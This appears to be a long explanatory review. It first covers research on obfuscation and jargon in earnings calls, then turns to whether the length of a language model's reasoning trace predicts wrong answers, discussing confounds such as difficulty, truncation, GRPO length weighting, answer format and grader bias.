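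Earnings grew less over the following year when the obfuscation part was larger, and more when the information part was larger. The regressions control for how far earnings beat or missed expectations, the tone of the managers' language and stable differences between companies. The effects are small. An increase of one standard deviation in the obfuscation part of the presentation goes with earnings growth lower by 0.12% of the company's assets, or about 2% of the standard deviation of earnings growth.

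The link was about three times as strong at companies whose quarterly earnings per share were between zero and three cents higher than a year before. These companies are the most likely to have adjusted their figures to avoid reporting a fall, and Lo and colleagues found that similar firms wrote less readable reports.

Analysts responded in the right direction to both parts, lowering their forecasts of next year's earnings after calls with more obfuscation and raising them after calls with more informative complexity. They did not respond to the overall Fog of managers' answers, which suggests that they were reacting to something more specific than difficult language. They wouldn't need a formula to do this, because an analyst who asks a simple question can notice when the reply is tangled.

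Recognising obfuscation didn't make up for the information analysts were missing. After calls with more obfuscation in the answers, their forecasts became less accurate and differed more from one another. This also suggests that candid managers with complicated news don't account for most of the obfuscation part, because their answers should have left analysts better informed.

Investors did less well. Share prices fell by about 0.11% around the call for each extra point of obfuscation in either the presentation or the answers, and didn't fall further afterwards, so investors seem to have recognized the bad sign at once. They did not react to informative complexity during the call, but share prices of companies whose calls had more of it rose later, including in the days around the first analyst report after the call. For a while, investors undervalued companies whose managers were explaining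 something complicated and promising.

Bushee and Huang found that this delay disappeared when investors themselves asked questions during the call. People who ask a question may be better able than silent listeners to judge whether the answer addresses it. Calls where investors ask questions may differ in other ways, but the result fits with the faster response of analysts, who ask most of the questions.

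Plain language can mislead readers too. After an experiment with 203 participants, Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp warned that a readable report may lead investors to rely too heavily on the company's own account, according to the American Accounting Association.

### Jargon between experts

Technical terms may keep a patient from following a conversation between two surgeons, but they let the surgeons be quick and exact. Barth, Mansouri and Wöbbeking (2025), in *Information Flow and Market Efficiency*, examined whether financial jargon works the same way on earnings calls, where most participants are experts.

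The study used managers' answers to questions from 137,144 calls by 5,084 US companies between 2005 and 2019. It measured jargon as the percentage of words that appear in a finance glossary of more than 8,500 entries, after removing common English words. A 500-word answer with 30 glossary words would score 6. This measure is quite different from the Fog index, which doesn't count short financial terms such as "hedge" and "yield" as complex words.

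Barth and colleagues estimated how well informed the market was in two ways. They compared trading in a company's shares just after the call with trading over an earlier period of 30 trading days, because investors who fear that others know more tend to postpone their trades until the uncertainty has passed. They also measured the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which dealers will buy a share and the price at which they will sell it. Dealers widen this gap when they fear trading with someone who knows more than they do. Calls with more jargon were followed by more trading and narrower spreads, so the jargon seems to have helped investors understand the company.

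The companies chose how much jargon to use, however, and a bad quarter might both call for more technical explanation and make the shares harder to value. Barth and colleagues therefore looked at a change in jargon that was unrelated to companies' results. Managers used less jargon on calls after the Plain Writing Act of 2010, a US law that promotes clear language. When the researchers estimated the effect of jargon from this change alone, they again found that more jargon left the market better informed. They conclude that the law may have unintentionally made markets less efficient.

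This second test is weaker than it sounds. The Act requires federal agencies to write clearly and doesn't regulate what managers say on calls, so any effect on them is indirect. It also took effect soon after the financial crisis, when much else in US markets was changing. The result agrees with the simpler comparison within companies, but it shouldn't add much confidence.

Other studies suggest that complex language can help readers who are able to use it. *The long-term consequences of disclosure complexity on a firm's information environment*, a University of Alabama dissertation, finds that outsiders are relatively better informed about firms with complex disclosures once the immediate reaction to a report has passed. Aghamolla and Smith found that companies with very good or very bad news tend to write the most complex reports, and that this tendency is stronger where large institutions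 own more of the shares. This fits their view that some of the technical detail is meant for experts.

If precise terms carry information, a manager can conceal it by avoiding them. Barth and colleagues point out that a lack of jargon may show that a manager is unwilling or unable to be exact, and they cite earlier research in which managers avoided unfavourable figures or refused to answer. Vague words can have a similar effect. *Straight Talkers and Vague Talkers* (Dzieliński, Wagner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that analysts and the stock market responded less, and more slowly, to earnings news from executives who often used words such as "approximately", "probably" and "maybe" on earnings calls.

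The Fog index would miss much of this. "Sales fell 14% because our largest customer cancelled its order" has one long word in ten and scores 8, while "Sales were maybe a bit soft this year" has no long words in eight and scores 3.2. The second sentence is much easier to read, but it leaves out nearly everything an investor would want to know.

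## Reasoning length on right and wrong answers

A company writes one annual report a year, so accounting researchers never see how it would have described the same year if the results had been better. Models are easier to study because a researcher can give a model the same mathematics problem fifty times, check every answer and count the tokens in every reasoning trace.

Researchers began making such comparisons soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* credits Dimakis with first noticing that R1's wrong answers on AIME 2024 came with longer traces than its right ones. The *Thoughtology* researchers sampled 50 traces for each of the 30 AIME problems, and one for each problem in MATH-500 (competition problems of varying difficulty) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). Wrong answers had longer traces on average in all three sets. The researchers also found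 some evidence that the traces behind wrong answers repeated phrases more often.

Models other than R1 show the same pattern. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found it in nearly all the models they tested, mostly small open ones, on six sets of mathematics problems. Short responses were much more likely to be right, and errors became more common with length, especially beyond 10,000 tokens.

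Wrong answers may be longer partly because researchers limit how many tokens a model can write. A model that reaches the limit stops in the middle of its reasoning, usually without giving an answer, and this maximum-length attempt counts as wrong. A few such cut-offs would make wrong answers longer on average even if length were otherwise unrelated to correctness. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that responses close to their limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. But wrong answers also tended to be longer among complete responses well below the limit, so cut-offs can't be the only cause. This pattern was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions.

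Studies outside mathematics have found similar results. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, reports that models generally wrote more tokens on questions they got wrong, regardless of size or developer. Truncated responses probably explain little of this, since only one model hit the length limit on more than a tenth of its attempts. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested whether models can work out what other people believe, found that errors clustered among extremely long responses. This pattern was strongest on the hardest of the three question sets and weakest on the easiest.

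### Why pooled averages mislead

These comparisons mix easy questions with hard ones, and that alone can produce the whole pattern. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and always writes the same amount for a question of a given difficulty:

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Hard | 40 | 60 | 4,000 |

The 130 right answers average (90 × 1,000 + 40 × 4,000) / 130 = 1,923 tokens, and the 70 wrong ones average (10 × 1,000 + 60 × 4,000) / 70 = 3,571. Wrong answers are nearly twice as long on average, and length would have an AUROC of about 0.77. But within the 1,000-token group and within the 4,000-token group, right and wrong answers are equally long, so length can't distinguish them.

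Real test sets also differ in both difficulty and response length. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. It got 83% right on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, and averaged 3,442 tokens. On AIME it got 37% right and averaged 11,382 tokens. If the two sets were pooled, wrong answers would be longer on average, even if length were unrelated to correctness within each set. Hochlehnert and colleagues pooled sets with at least as large a gap in accuracy. One of their models got 85% right on MATH-500 and 22% on AIME 2025.

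R1's results on multiplication are close to the invented example. In *Thoughtology*, R1 multiplied pairs of numbers of equal length. It was always right on numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong on numbers of more than twelve, whether its trace was short or long for a problem of that size. Accuracy varied with trace length only for numbers of seven to eleven digits.

Some studies interpret the pooled pattern too confidently. *MolecularIQ* (2026), a test of chemical reasoning, reports that failed responses were substantially longer than successful ones in the ten best models it tested, and suggests that the models were struggling unproductively. But it compares questions that a model failed on every attempt with questions that it got right on every attempt, and the failed questions were presumably harder.

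To check whether difficulty affects length, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) measures difficulty by how long people spent on the same puzzles, not by the models' answers. Puzzles that took people longer also drew longer traces from all five reasoning models with usable results, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, showed no such link (−0.05). So difficulty does lengthen traces, but the correlations are weak, and much of the variation in length must come from something else or from difficulties that people and models don't share.

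### Asking the same question repeatedly

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question avoids this problem. Yi and colleagues took 150 questions, 30 from each of five mathematics sets, and had two small models answer each one ten times. They discarded the questions that a model got right every time or wrong every time, since there was nothing to compare. For each remaining question, they subtracted the average length of the right answers from the average length of the wrong ones.

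Wrong answers averaged 5,541 tokens longer than right ones in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 longer in the 7-billion-parameter model. Both gaps exceed the average length of the larger model's complete answers to Minerva, one of the five problem sets, which was 5,034 tokens. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain these gaps, because each comparison is between answers to the same problem.

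Cut-offs may still explain much of the gap. Yi and colleagues evaluated their models with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and they don't mention removing the answers that reached it. Suppose that the right answers to a problem average 6,000 tokens, that half of the wrong answers also average 6,000, and that the other half run to the limit. The wrong answers then average 11,000 tokens, 5,000 more than the right ones, even though the wrong answers that the model finished are no longer than the right ones. This is plausible, because the paper prints an example in which the smaller model's trace collapses into a jumble of "Wait" and stray words. A reader hardly needs length as a warning there, because the trace gives no sensible answer to trust.

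*Re²* (2026) supports the main finding with many more attempts per question. It sampled 128 responses to each problem and found that longer responses were less accurate, both across the whole set and within individual problems of varying difficulty.

Within a single problem, though, accuracy may rise with length before it falls. *Thoughtology* sorted R1's 50 traces for each AIME problem into five groups by length. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate length on several problems, and also when averaged over all 30. A very short trace can therefore be a bad sign too, perhaps because the model has skipped a step it needed. This pattern is compatible with a negative correlation overall, as long as enough of the traces are longer than the peak length. Each group held only ten traces on average, so the curve for any single problem is rough.

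The peak also falls at different lengths for different problems. A trace of 9,000 tokens may be short for one AIME problem and long for another, and a user can't tell which without asking the same question several more times.

### Obscured code, where the gap nearly disappears

Programmers sometimes scramble their code so that outsiders can't easily copy it. The scrambled program does the same thing but is much harder to follow. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, used this scrambling to vary difficulty while leaving the right answer unchanged. They took 50 short programs, produced four scrambled versions of each, and asked nine models with at most about 8 billion parameters to predict the code's output.

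Across the programs, average accuracy and average trace length had a rank correlation of −0.52, which is strong by the standards of this field. Accuracy was about 43% to 54%, depending on the version of the code, for the third of tasks with the shortest traces, and 20% to 28% for the third with the longest.

The difference between right and wrong answers was much smaller:

| Version of the code | Average tokens, right answers | Average tokens, wrong answers |
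|---|---|---|
| Original | 911 | 978 |
| Meaningless names | 925 | 1,011 |
| Misleading names | 962 | 1,014 |
| Rearranged steps | 976 | 1,024 |
| Meaningless names and rearranged steps | 938 | 1,028 |

Wrong answers were 5% to 10% longer, but the difference was not statistically significant after Le and colleagues controlled for the program and model (p = 0.33, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time). They attribute the correlation of −0.52 to harder programs leading to both longer traces and more errors, so they interpret length as a sign of a hard task rather than a confused model.

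The last row of the table shows another way averages can mislead. Right answers were shorter on the most heavily scrambled code than on code with only rearranged steps, which seems backwards. Le and colleagues think this happened because the models could solve only the simplest programs by that point, and simple programs need short traces. This change in which programs were solved could lower the average even if the models were no more concise.

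This result doesn't necessarily contradict *ShorterBetter*, because the tasks are very different. To predict what a program outputs, a model mostly has to follow the program's instructions in order, and if it misreads a line, it can still reach a wrong answer in the same number of steps. A competition problem doesn't come with instructions, so a model that starts badly may try one method after another and add thousands of tokens to its trace. The code traces averaged only about 1,000 tokens, which left less room for a difference in length between right and wrong answers. The non-significant result also means only that this study couldn't distinguish a difference from chance, not that there was none.

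### Flat results and reversals

The pattern also varies between models on the same task. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, sorted answers to MATH-500 problems by length. Accuracy dropped sharply towards the longest traces for DeepSeek-R1 and for a small model trained to imitate it, but stayed nearly flat for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Thinking. A limit of 8,192 tokens may have contributed to the drops.

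Another result from the same study may explain why the length of Qwen3's traces is such a weak indicator of whether its answers are right. Zhai and colleagues cut short traces that had led to right answers and forced the model to answer immediately. For at least half of Qwen3's right answers on MATH-500, the model could answer correctly after only the first step, yet those traces averaged about 62 steps. If a model habitually writes dozens of steps it doesn't need, a long trace is weak evidence that its answer is wrong. This can't be the full explanation, because R1 also wrote many unnecessary steps, though fewer than Qwen3.

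Developers can also change how much a model writes. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), researchers trained a smaller Qwen3 model to reason more briefly, which shortened its reasoning on both right and wrong answers. Wrong answers still tended to have longer traces. But a rule tuned on the original model, such as "distrust anything over 8,000 tokens", would miss many of the new version's errors.

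In at least one task, longer reasoning traces were associated with slightly better results. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) gave models the text of 292 academic papers and had them reconstruct each paper's original diagram of causes and effects, showing for instance that rainfall affects the grain harvest. The score combined how many of a model's proposed causes and links were valid with how many of the real ones it found.

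| Model | Correlation of trace length with score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.168 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.163 | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.096 | 0.101 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.093 | 0.113 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.049 | 0.408 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.030 | 0.699 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.168 means length accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores, and only the top two results are statistically significant. Some of QwQ's longest traces contained repeated small changes to formatting, which wouldn't help reconstruct a diagram.

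Still, DeepSeek-R1's longer traces went with wrong answers in mathematics but with slightly better diagrams here. The difference between the tasks may explain this. The diagrams had 37 links on average, and the models' main failing was leaving most of them out. A model that spends longer going through the paper may find a few more links, whereas a model that has found the one answer to a mathematics problem gains nothing by continuing. The scoring also matters, since a diagram can be partly right, unlike an AIME answer.

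Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had the highest average score of the ten models tested. It averaged 0.50 on the quarter of papers where its reasoning traces were shortest and 0.58 on the quarter where they were longest, but the correlation between trace length and score across all the papers was not significant. Its visible traces may also be summaries, which can differ in length from the raw reasoning.

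Saklad and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but left them out of this analysis because their reasoning traces are hidden. *To Think or Not To Think* likewise leaves OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini out of its length comparison. The clearest evidence that wrong answers are longer than right answers to the same question therefore comes from small open models solving mathematics problems. It would be risky to assume that the strongest models of 2026 show a gap of the same size, or even in the same direction on every task.

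## How well length predicts an error, and why

Researchers use the AUROC to measure how well length predicts whether an individual answer is wrong, which the difference in average length doesn't show. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Length against stated confidence

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, measured this for six reasoning models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, mostly about medicine, science and general knowledge. Eight datasets are multiple choice, and the other two ask factual questions with short free-form answers.

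The obvious alternative to measuring length is to ask the model how sure it is. Devic and colleagues tried asking for a phrase such as "highly likely", for a number from 0 to 100, and for five guesses with a confidence for each. These are the average AUROCs when they asked for a number:

| Model | Stated confidence | Trace length | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (not a reasoning model) | 0.684 | 0.598 | 0.674 |
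| iw-SFT-32B | 0.745 | 0.738 | 0.766 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.771 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 0.724 | 0.685 | 0.746 |
| Nemotron-7B | 0.664 | 0.695 | 0.712 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.620 | 0.625 | 0.660 |

In the reasoning models, length predicted errors about as well as stated confidence did. It was a much worse predictor in Qwen2.5-32B, the non-reasoning model from which developers made the four larger reasoning models. Length also works without any change to the prompt. When the researchers asked OpenThinker2 only for an answer, the AUROC of its trace length was 0.735, almost the same as before.

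Devic and colleagues put the two signals on a common scale before adding them, measuring how many standard deviations each lies from its average. Suppose a model's stated confidence averages 85 with a standard deviation of 10, and its traces average 1,200 tokens with a standard deviation of 400. An answer with a confidence of 95 and a trace of 2,000 tokens gets −1 for its high confidence and +2 for its length, a total of +1. An answer with a confidence of 85 and a trace of 1,000 tokens gets 0 and −0.5, a total of −0.5. The first answer is more suspect, even though the model stated more confidence in it.

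For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, the sum of stated confidence and length predicted errors better than either one alone in 110 of 120 comparisons. One likely reason is that stated confidence is coarse. Skywork-OR1 gave only multiples of five, very often 85 or 95, so many answers were tied, and length can separate them.

Length predicted errors much better on some datasets than on others, which the averages don't show. OpenThinker2's trace length had an AUROC of 0.841 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only 0.584 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions of which the model got 46% right. Length generally worked less well on datasets where the models were less accurate. Responses were also limited to 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so some of the long wrong answers may be attempts that reached the limit before finishing.

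### Whether hard questions explain the link

Devic and colleagues checked whether length still predicts errors among questions of similar difficulty. They tested OpenThinker2 on 10,000 mathematics problems from DeepMath-103K, where another language model had rated each problem's difficulty. Right answers had longer traces on problems rated harder. But within every difficulty level, including the hardest, length still predicted errors better than chance.

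This rules out only the simplest version of the difficulty explanation. Two problems with the same rating can differ greatly in difficulty for a particular model, perhaps because its training data included a problem similar to one of them. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that other measures of difficulty might track trace length better. Comparing repeated attempts at the same question controls for difficulty better, and Yi and colleagues found large gaps there too, although cut-offs may have inflated them.

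### A penalty that shrinks with length

Training could also create the link. The algorithm that DeepSeek used to train R1, which compares each attempt with the rest of its group, is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, write out the quantity that GRPO increases, which in slightly simplified notation is:

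J = average over problems of (1/G) × Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) × Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ)

G is the number of attempts at the problem, Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, and |yᵢ| is its length in tokens. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability the model now gives token t divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt. The clipping keeps a single update from changing the model too much. At the start of an update every ρ equals 1, so each token has a weight of Aᵢ/|yᵢ|.

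The division by |yᵢ| matters because it spreads an attempt's advantage across its tokens. In the earlier example with 4 right attempts out of 16, a wrong attempt has an advantage of about −0.58. If it is 500 tokens long, each token carries −0.58/500, or −0.00116. If it is 5,000 tokens long, each token carries −0.000116, a tenth as much. Training therefore discourages the text of a long wrong attempt only weakly. Among right attempts, training reinforces each token of a short attempt more strongly than each token of a long one.

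*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and warned that it may make wrong answers progressively longer. Some evidence supports this. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone. When Nohara and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with GRPO, its wrong answers became much longer than its right ones. The lengths of its attempts at the same problem had a standard deviation of 1.10 times their average, so dividing by length gave the attempts very unequal weights. In a model that had already learned to write long traces, the ratio was 0.45 and GRPO training was stable.

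But the gap can exist before GRPO. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 grade-school word problems averaged 281 tokens before training, and right ones averaged 212. After 100 steps of GRPO, the averages were 295 and 212, so most of the gap existed before training. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, because right and wrong attempts usually contribute about equally to an update. That balance might keep the average length steady, but it shouldn't prevent a gap, since shorter right answers and longer wrong ones both widen it.

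Devic and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the division. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and another with Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the 1/|yᵢ| term. Over the ten datasets, the average AUROC of length was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after Dr. GRPO. If the division had caused the link, the AUROC should have been lower after Dr. GRPO than after GRPO.

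The division did affect the longest answers. On TriviaQA, wrong answers after GRPO averaged 2,846 characters and right ones 795, while after Dr. GRPO the averages were 1,314 and 1,003. But the medians after GRPO were only 836 and 631, so a minority of very long wrong answers produced most of the difference in averages. The AUROC depends only on which answer is longer, so it barely changes when a long wrong answer becomes several times longer.

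Length became only slightly more predictive under either algorithm, so the experiment is less decisive than it looks. Two datasets with free-form answers account for more than two-thirds of the average gain under Dr. GRPO. Devic and colleagues also point to Skywork-OR1, whose developers removed the length division from its reinforcement learning. Its right answers on TriviaQA averaged 2,666 characters and its wrong ones at least 4,601. But the researchers acknowledge that Skywork-OR1 could have inherited this gap, because its developers built it on R1-Distill, a model trained to imitate R1's traces. All six reasoning models in the main comparison learned from R1's traces, either directly or through one intermediate model, so a tendency that R1 acquired from GRPO could have spread to all of them.

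### Counting "maybe"

Devic and colleagues think the more important cause is the number of points at which a trace could have gone in a different direction. A model chooses each token from a set of probabilities. After "17 × 20 =" nearly all the probability may be on "340", but elsewhere several continuations may be about equally likely. Entropy measures this spread:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

If one continuation has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, the entropy is 0.06. With four equally likely continuations, it is 1.39. Researchers call words that tend to appear at high-entropy points "forking" tokens. In reasoning models, these include "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "another".

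For each dataset, the researchers found the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy and counted them in every trace. In OpenThinker2, this count had an average AUROC of 0.738, against 0.728 for trace length in the same test. A single well-chosen word reached 0.724, and on seven of the ten datasets that word was "maybe". The researchers chose each dataset's word after seeing which answers were wrong, which inflates the result a little. These results fit the explanation that long traces come from uncertainty.

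But a long text contains more of almost any word. In the two reasoning models that Devic and colleagues examined, the rank correlation between the count and trace length was typically above 0.8. Another of their word lists, which includes a word as common as "or", also predicted errors about as well as length did. These results make it hard to tell whether the words themselves matter or whether counting them is just an indirect measure of length.

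Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried to separate the effect of hedging from that of length. On MATH-500, the number of hedging words in Qwen3-8B's output predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807. Althoubi then used the length of each output to predict its hedge count, working with ranks, and scored the output by the difference between the actual and predicted values, so that an answer scored high only if it hedged more than others of its length. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Althoubi concludes that hedge counts are really a measure of length.

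The exact figure depends on the correction. When Althoubi divided the number of hedges by length instead, the AUROC fell only to 0.611. On Google's Gemma-3-12B, the first correction lowered the AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148, which means the corrected score usually ranked correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones. The correction may have reintroduced length in reverse. If most outputs contain no hedges, subtracting a prediction based on length ranks them almost entirely by length, with the longest looking least suspect.

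Even if 0.474 is right, it shows only that a user who knows a trace's length gains nothing by also counting hedges. It doesn't show whether uncertainty makes traces longer. If each "wait" led to another 300 tokens of checking, for example, the hedges would cause the extra length, and comparing traces of equal length would remove the effect that Devic and colleagues describe.

Token probabilities can be used to measure a model's uncertainty before a trace is complete. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, tracked several measures of uncertainty, including entropy, through the traces of five small models. They summarized each trace by its average uncertainty early, midway and late, and by how steeply and steadily the uncertainty fell. A classifier using these features predicted wrong answers to grade-school word problems with AUROCs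 of 0.727 to 0.807. When it used only the first 300 tokens, its best AUROC was 0.801. Uncertainty fell more steeply in traces that led to right answers.

This is better evidence for the uncertainty explanation than a word count, because trace length is not one of the features, but it is limited to easy mathematics. On a set of logic puzzles, the results ranged from 0.799 down to 0.519, which is close to guessing. In addition, many answers to grade-school problems end before 300 tokens, so "early" can mean most of the answer.

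### Reasoning switched on and off

Devic and colleagues concluded that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training. Althoubi's main experiment casts doubt on this. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so Althoubi could switch reasoning on and off in the same trained model. The experiment tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in both modes, along with two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models. Counting each Qwen3 mode separately, that makes eight models. Each answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 answers.

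These are the AUROCs of output length on MATH-500:

| Model | Reasoning | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | No | 0.929 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | Yes | 0.897 |
| Gemma-3-12B | No | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.865 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | Yes | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.838 |

Length predicted errors just as well without reasoning as with it. The average was 0.878 for the four models that answered without reasoning and 0.872 for the four that used it. Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would predict errors better with reasoning, and recorded that the prediction failed.

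The evidence that length can predict errors without reasoning training comes from two models in one family, Gemma, which Althoubi describes as having had no such training. Qwen3 has had it, even when its reasoning is switched off. Switching reasoning on did raise the AUROC in both Qwen3 models, by 0.030 in the smaller and 0.011 in the larger. These differences are small, but they go in the direction Althoubi originally predicted.

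All of these values are much higher than Devic and colleagues' averages. MATH-500 mixes easy and hard problems, and differences in difficulty probably explain much of length's predictive power there. Cut-offs can't explain much of it, because every model hit the limit of 32,768 tokens on fewer than 1% of its MATH-500 attempts. They may matter more on AMC, another mathematics competition, where the study's AUROC was highest (0.965). Olmo-3-Think-32B got 5.7% of its AMC attempts wrong and hit the limit on 2.6%, so cut-offs could account for nearly half of its errors there.

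### How the form of the answer reconciles the two studies

Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. Across the eight models, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. Althoubi argues that length barely varies on multiple-choice and short factual questions, which Devic and colleagues mostly used. A model can name the vitamin that prevents scurvy in one line, whether its answer is right or wrong. On a competition problem, even an ordinary model has to write out its working, which gets longer as the problem gets harder.

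This explains how length could help predict errors on MATH-500 without reasoning training. It doesn't explain why reasoning training made length a better predictor in the study by Devic and colleagues, because they gave the same questions to the ordinary model and the reasoning models. The change in the traces may explain the improvement. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B wrote an average of 755 characters when it was right and 886 when it was wrong, a much smaller gap than Skywork-OR1's. Reasoning training seems to have let the models write more when they had trouble with a factual question, as they already could in competition mathematics.

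So the two findings are compatible. Length can predict errors only if it varies with how well the attempt is going, and either an open-ended problem or reasoning training can make it do so.

Multiple choice has a further disadvantage, which is that a model can guess right. A lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one, so no signal in the text can separate them. Althoubi works out the highest AUROC that any such signal could reach if a model either knows an answer or guesses at random:

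K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

highest AUROC = K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × c/a

Here a is the model's accuracy, c is the chance of guessing right, and K is the share of questions the model gets right without guessing. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% right on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. That gives K = (0.386 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.181, so the model got 18% right without guessing and guessed on the rest. These make up 47% of its right answers. A perfect signal would rank all of them as safer than the wrong answers, but it could do so only half the time for the other 53%, which are lucky guesses. The highest possible AUROC is therefore 0.47 + 0.53/2, or about 0.735.

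Guessing matters less for accurate models and for questions with more options. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the limit is about 0.99, but length scored no higher than 0.798 for any model on any multiple-choice set.

Format may not be the real cause, either. All of Althoubi's open-ended questions are mathematics, while the multiple-choice sets cover mostly other subjects, so subject could explain part of the difference. The multiple-choice traces also weren't always short. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B averaged 4,896 tokens on MMLU-Pro and 5,251 on MATH-500. Devic and colleagues found AUROCs above 0.8 on some multiple-choice sets, including one of medical exam questions, so length isn't always a weak signal on multiple-choice questions.

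Format probably also explains much of another result from Althoubi. For all eight models, the AUROC of length was lower on the other four benchmarks combined than on MATH-500, by 0.079 to 0.220. Althoubi calls length the least portable signal in the study. But about three-quarters of the questions in those four benchmarks are multiple choice, so the drop doesn't show that length would fail on a new set of open-ended mathematics problems.

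### When the grader is sensitive to length

A link between length and errors can also come from the way researchers decide which answers are wrong. With thousands of free-form answers they usually leave this to a program, and some common programs measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L (F1), for example, combines the share of the answer's words that match with the share of the reference's words that match:

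F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "Paris". The reply "Paris" has a precision, recall and F1 of 1. The reply "The capital of France is Paris" also has a recall of 1, but only one of its six words matches, so its precision is 1/6 and its F1 is 0.29. Many studies count an answer as right only if its F1 is above 0.5. Under that rule the second reply is marked wrong even though it is correct, so length appears to predict an error when the extra words only lowered the score.

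Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested how much the choice of grader matters. They used seven graders to mark the same answers, from four models on four datasets, and compared how well eight methods, including length, predicted errors. Length looked competitive under graders based on shared words or similar wording, but came last when another language model judged the answers. The researchers also had four people mark each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed most closely with the human marks.

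The grading mistakes in Santilli and colleagues' example depend on length, so they can make length seem to predict errors when it doesn't. Random mistakes would do less harm, because they only pull the AUROC towards 0.5.

This problem probably doesn't explain the results of either Devic and colleagues or Althoubi. Devic and colleagues used a language model as the judge, while Althoubi checked only whether the final number or option letter matched exactly. One small exception is that the Gemma models sometimes answered a multiple-choice question with a calculated value instead of a letter, which the grader marked as wrong. Those responses were longer than usual, so the AUROC for Gemma on multiple choice is probably a little too high. This doesn't affect the open-ended results.

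### Why a good AUROC can still give poor alarms

Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, and a cut-off on length flags 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. It flags 70 wrong answers and 270 right ones, so only about one in five flagged answers is wrong. If the logarithms of the lengths follow bell curves with the same spread for right and wrong answers, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.77, which is higher than any of the averages Devic and colleagues found for length.

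With a stricter cut-off, most flags are still false alarms, and most errors go unflagged. On the same assumptions, a cut-off that flags only 5% of the right answers catches about 28 of the 100 wrong ones and also flags 45 right ones.

The flags would be more reliable if errors were more common. If half of the answers were wrong, the first cut-off would flag 350 wrong answers and 150 right ones, so 70% of its flags would be correct. But this assumes length separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on harder questions, and Devic and colleagues found that it tends to do worse there.

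The cut-off also has to suit the questions. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B averaged 16,058 tokens on AIME problems, more than three times its average on MMLU-Pro. Flagging every answer longer than 10,000 tokens might be sensible for MMLU-Pro, but it would flag a large share of the AIME answers, most of which were right.

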